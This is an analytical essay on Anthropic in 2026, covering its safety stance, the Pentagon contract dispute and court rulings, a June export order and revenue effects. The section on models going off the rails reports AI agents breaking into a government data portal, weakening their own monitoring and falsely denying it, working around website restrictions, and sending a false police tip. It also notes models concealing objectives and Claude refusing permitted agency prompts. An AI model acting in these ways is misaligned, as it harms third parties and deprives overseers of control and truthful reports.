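Nate Soares, a researcher who has warned of extinction by AI for many years, writes as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one would do it more safely than competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances". He complains that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation.

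Soares is right that this was evasive, although Amodei has not hidden his opinion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes those odds and keeps building AI must also believe they would be worse if he stopped. Whether they would be worse depends, again, on whether rivals follow Anthropic's example.

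Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Amodei repeated his call for slower development at a San Francisco conference in September, and that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Huang told the same conference, "Run as fast as you can." He supplies chips to Anthropic's rivals and is not a rival himself, but his answer suggests that Anthropic still had much of the industry to persuade.

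### When models went off the rails

Mhatre predicted in 2025 that Anthropic's attention to safety would benefit the company once AI models went badly wrong, which he said had not yet happened. He will be right only if there is a serious failure and enough customers then conclude that Anthropic is safer than their current supplier and switch.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, Fortune reported. In June one agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe, and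 one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

2026 was not a fair test of Mhatre's prediction, because Anthropic was in trouble as well as OpenAI. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

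Anthropic also damaged its claim to candour. The letter to Congress, one of the items on Calvin's list, said that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had bad goals. The company later retreated from this explanation. A badly configured test can explain why an agent had access to a real website, but not why it bypassed a barrier there.

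A customer would have had trouble deciding from these reports which supplier was safer. OpenAI disclosed more cases, but a developer that runs more agents or looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it. Mhatre's prediction assumes that people can tell from accidents which developers were careful, but this was mostly not possible with the accidents of 2026.

No published data show that customers moved to Anthropic because of these cases. Most of OpenAI's cases date from May and June, but the public learned about many of them only in the autumn, so any effect on sales should appear in the last quarter's results, which neither company has published. Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November. Mhatre would have hoped for that, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and a company that has been cutting its prices can take in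 the same revenue from more customers.

Mhatre could fairly say that his moment still hasn't come, because none of these incidents was a disaster. But Anthropic doesn't assure investors that a disaster would involve a rival's models rather than its own. Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, and that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Lawyers include almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show how likely any of the outcomes is.

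On 30 November Amodei announced a more direct test of whether customers and rivals care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse filters. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

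A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the announcement went further than he expected. But the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime.

Customers could wait longer, because nobody outside the company knows when it will consider its filters good enough. If they want the most capable model, some will move to OpenAI or Google as soon as either releases a better one. If they stay, they may value caution, or they may just find switching a nuisance. OpenAI and Google can delay a training run of their own or use the six weeks to catch up.

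## The US government's measures against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began over two contract clauses, is the clearest case of the company losing a customer because of its principles. By the end of February 2026, the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Seven months earlier, when Schumpeter portrayed Amodei as isolated in Washington, Amodei's opponents there had done little more than criticize him.

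### A favoured supplier

The Pentagon and Anthropic were on good terms when the column appeared in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their dealings. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government.

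National security customers used Claude Gov, a separate version whose looser terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

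### The ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. From December Amodei exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

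The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of a later court ruling, cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role its own technology played in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of its technology.

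Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military can't do without it.

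Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and rent Anthropic much of its computing power.

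### The arguments over "any lawful use"

The government's first argument is that elected officials and their officers should decide what the military does, within the limits set by Congress and the courts. Hegseth said that a supplier with limits of its own was trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer facing a drone swarm attack could not wait for the company to answer. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but having to call even occasionally would be a problem in a war.

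The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse an order that the contract allows, because Anthropic trains principles into the model. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling, notes that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a commander can't tell from inspecting a model how it will behave in an untested situation.

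Michael feared that Anthropic might deliberately build its moral judgements into a later version of Claude. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping the version it had already tested, but it would fall behind as AI improved. Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the military, and checking each use would have taken time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, is a think-tank close to Trump.

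Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, it said that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic objected that the law on surveillance was inadequate. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that the government has often claimed it may buy commercial data about Americans in bulk. Such data were less threatening when people had to read them. An AI model could combine millions of people's locations, purchases and messages into individual profiles, perhaps without breaking any law, so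 a promise to obey the law would not address Anthropic's worry.

The government is right that a private company shouldn't supervise military operations, and Anthropic says it never wanted to. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually interpret the law first and secret programmes may never reach a court. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons will weaken if models become reliable enough, but its objection to surveillance becomes stronger as they improve.

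The Pentagon did not have to buy Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and OpenAI made a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" but said it had made clear that domestic surveillance was already illegal. It later admitted that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic". It renegotiated the deal to restrict intelligence agencies' use of its models, so the Pentagon could evidently accept some written limits.

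### The memo and the label

Within hours of Trump's post, Amodei sent his employees an angry memo. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "straight up lies" and described OpenAI's staff as "gullible". He thought the government disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its limits on military use.

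The Information published the memo on 4 March. It offended people who had sympathized with Anthropic, including some who pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's limits. Amodei apologized the next day for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views", which leaves it unclear how much of the memo he still believed. Anthropic denied leaking the memo and said it had no interest in escalating the dispute.

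The leak probably didn't cause the designation, because Hegseth had already signed it on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each based on a different law, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 2 March Michael had described Anthropic in a memorandum as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Soon afterwards he announced on X that there was no active negotiation.

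The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress has given the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under the newer law.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
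|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Judge set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

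In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, including Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her remark that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Her injunction explicitly left it free to do so (Lin, 2026).

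On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, made under section 4713, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict. The designation has therefore been in force since March.

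In the final ruling in August, Lin found very little evidence to support the designation. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth had already announced the designation. Michael said on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk from future versions. Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

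The D.C. Circuit's majority found the same risk sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He held that the supplier's motive doesn't matter under the newer law, so a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it in the relevant sense even if its intentions are noble.

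This reading is so broad that the Pentagon could designate any leading developer after a disagreement, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive and subversive acts, as the other verbs in the definition suggest. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and becoming a national security threat. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

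Both courts accepted that the constitution protects Amodei's advocacy, but they disagreed about whether it caused the government's measures. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's explanation of why it did not. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the clause.

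Lin concluded from what officials had written that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because Amodei's final refusal and his public criticism came in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's explanation, since he threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused to sign. Lin's inference from a later government filing that signing would not have saved the company is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's offer. She is more convincing on the breadth of the measures. A disputed clause in a military contract doesn't explain why the Treasury had to drop Claude or why a defence contractor could not use it for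 civilian work, though it may explain why the Pentagon dropped it.

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law, and it ruled only on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. Huamani (2026) notes in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work.

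Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the split vote and the conflict over free speech also make a rehearing more likely.

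The D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the case, from groups that include retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government.

### The export order of June

The government's other measure came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from the market. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

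American customers also lost access because of the export control. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, and a company that serves millions of users over the internet can't easily be sure that none of them is foreign. If the government forbids foreign access to a model at short notice, the safest way to comply may be to switch it off for everyone.

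There was a serious case for caution. Anthropic had kept Mythos from most customers for months because of the model's hacking ability. In the month of the order, the company proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. It could hardly object to the government having that power, though it later wanted officials to have to persuade a judge before using it.

The main criticism concerns the government's method. An executive order Trump issued that June called for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would show the government their top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that the administration had created a licensing system in practice, since it could force a model off the market and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release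 of GPT-5.6. Sacks, who advised the administration, was still warning against a "DMV for AI" in August, although its officials had begun deciding two months earlier which models could stay on sale.

A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Developers therefore have little way of knowing what would make officials intervene again, and the public can't check whether officials treat Anthropic and its rivals alike.

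### What the measures cost

The lost Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $14 billion in February.

Anthropic had much more to lose from frightened customers. More than 100 companies asked it about the measures, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Many defence contractors looked into ending their reliance on Anthropic. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships in the industry but did not quantify Anthropic's losses.

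The largest figure is Anthropic's forecast to Lin that, if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions. The evidence before Lin doesn't establish a loss of that size, because her injunction stopped the broadest measures after four weeks. A company asking for an injunction must also show that it will suffer serious harm, which gives it a reason to choose a high estimate.

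Even a loss of $3 billion would be about 9% of the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, with the section 4713 label in force throughout. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, though its shortage of computing power would have limited the gain.

The publicity from the break with the Pentagon also led to a surge in downloads of the Claude app. The effect on revenue was probably modest, because the app is free to download and subscriptions make up only about a fifth of Anthropic's sales. A hospital or bank is also unlikely to choose its software because a chief executive stood up to Trump.

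The effect of the June order is equally hard to see in the accounts. Nearly all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest, so the lost sales can't explain the slowdown that began in July. If the withdrawn models were the Mythos-class models that Anthropic had opened to everyone that same month, customers had also had little time to become dependent on them. But the episode gave any business that builds on Claude a good reason to keep a second supplier, and some may have done so later.

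Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it might lose customers over the Pentagon dispute, but the sales figures in the filing show no large loss of customers. Schumpeter's description of a company that thrives despite its enemies in Washington therefore remained accurate through the third quarter of 2026, though partly because a judge intervened.

### Were the critics of 2025 behind it?

Hegseth's post sounds like David Sacks. In it, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement Sacks had blamed for fear of AI since the previous summer. Sacks still had his White House job in February. Months of such attacks may have made it easier for Trump and Hegseth to see a contract dispute as a political insult.

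There is no good evidence of a closer connection. Neither Sacks nor Huang appears in Lin's chronology, in which Hegseth, Michael and Trump made the decisions. Huang had a reason not to want the measures, because Nvidia had pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic only three months before. The Pentagon had also signed its contract with Anthropic in July 2025, after both men had begun their attacks, and spent the following autumn trying to use Claude more widely. It would hardly have done that if their complaints had persuaded it that Anthropic was dangerous.

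Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its opinions, but she meant mainly what Amodei had said in public about the military's use of Claude. His forecast about jobs, his support for chip controls and his lobbying against the moratorium were separate disputes. The main evidence linking them to the punishment is a leaked memo in which Amodei named the company's support for regulation as one reason for the government's hostility. He wrote it to his staff in anger within hours of the ban, and he was giving his opinion of officials' motives, not reporting anything they had told him.

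The export order also seems to have had a separate cause. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company would not have done this. The White House also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, to hold back a powerful model. The new models' capabilities are a more likely reason for the order than a grudge, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.
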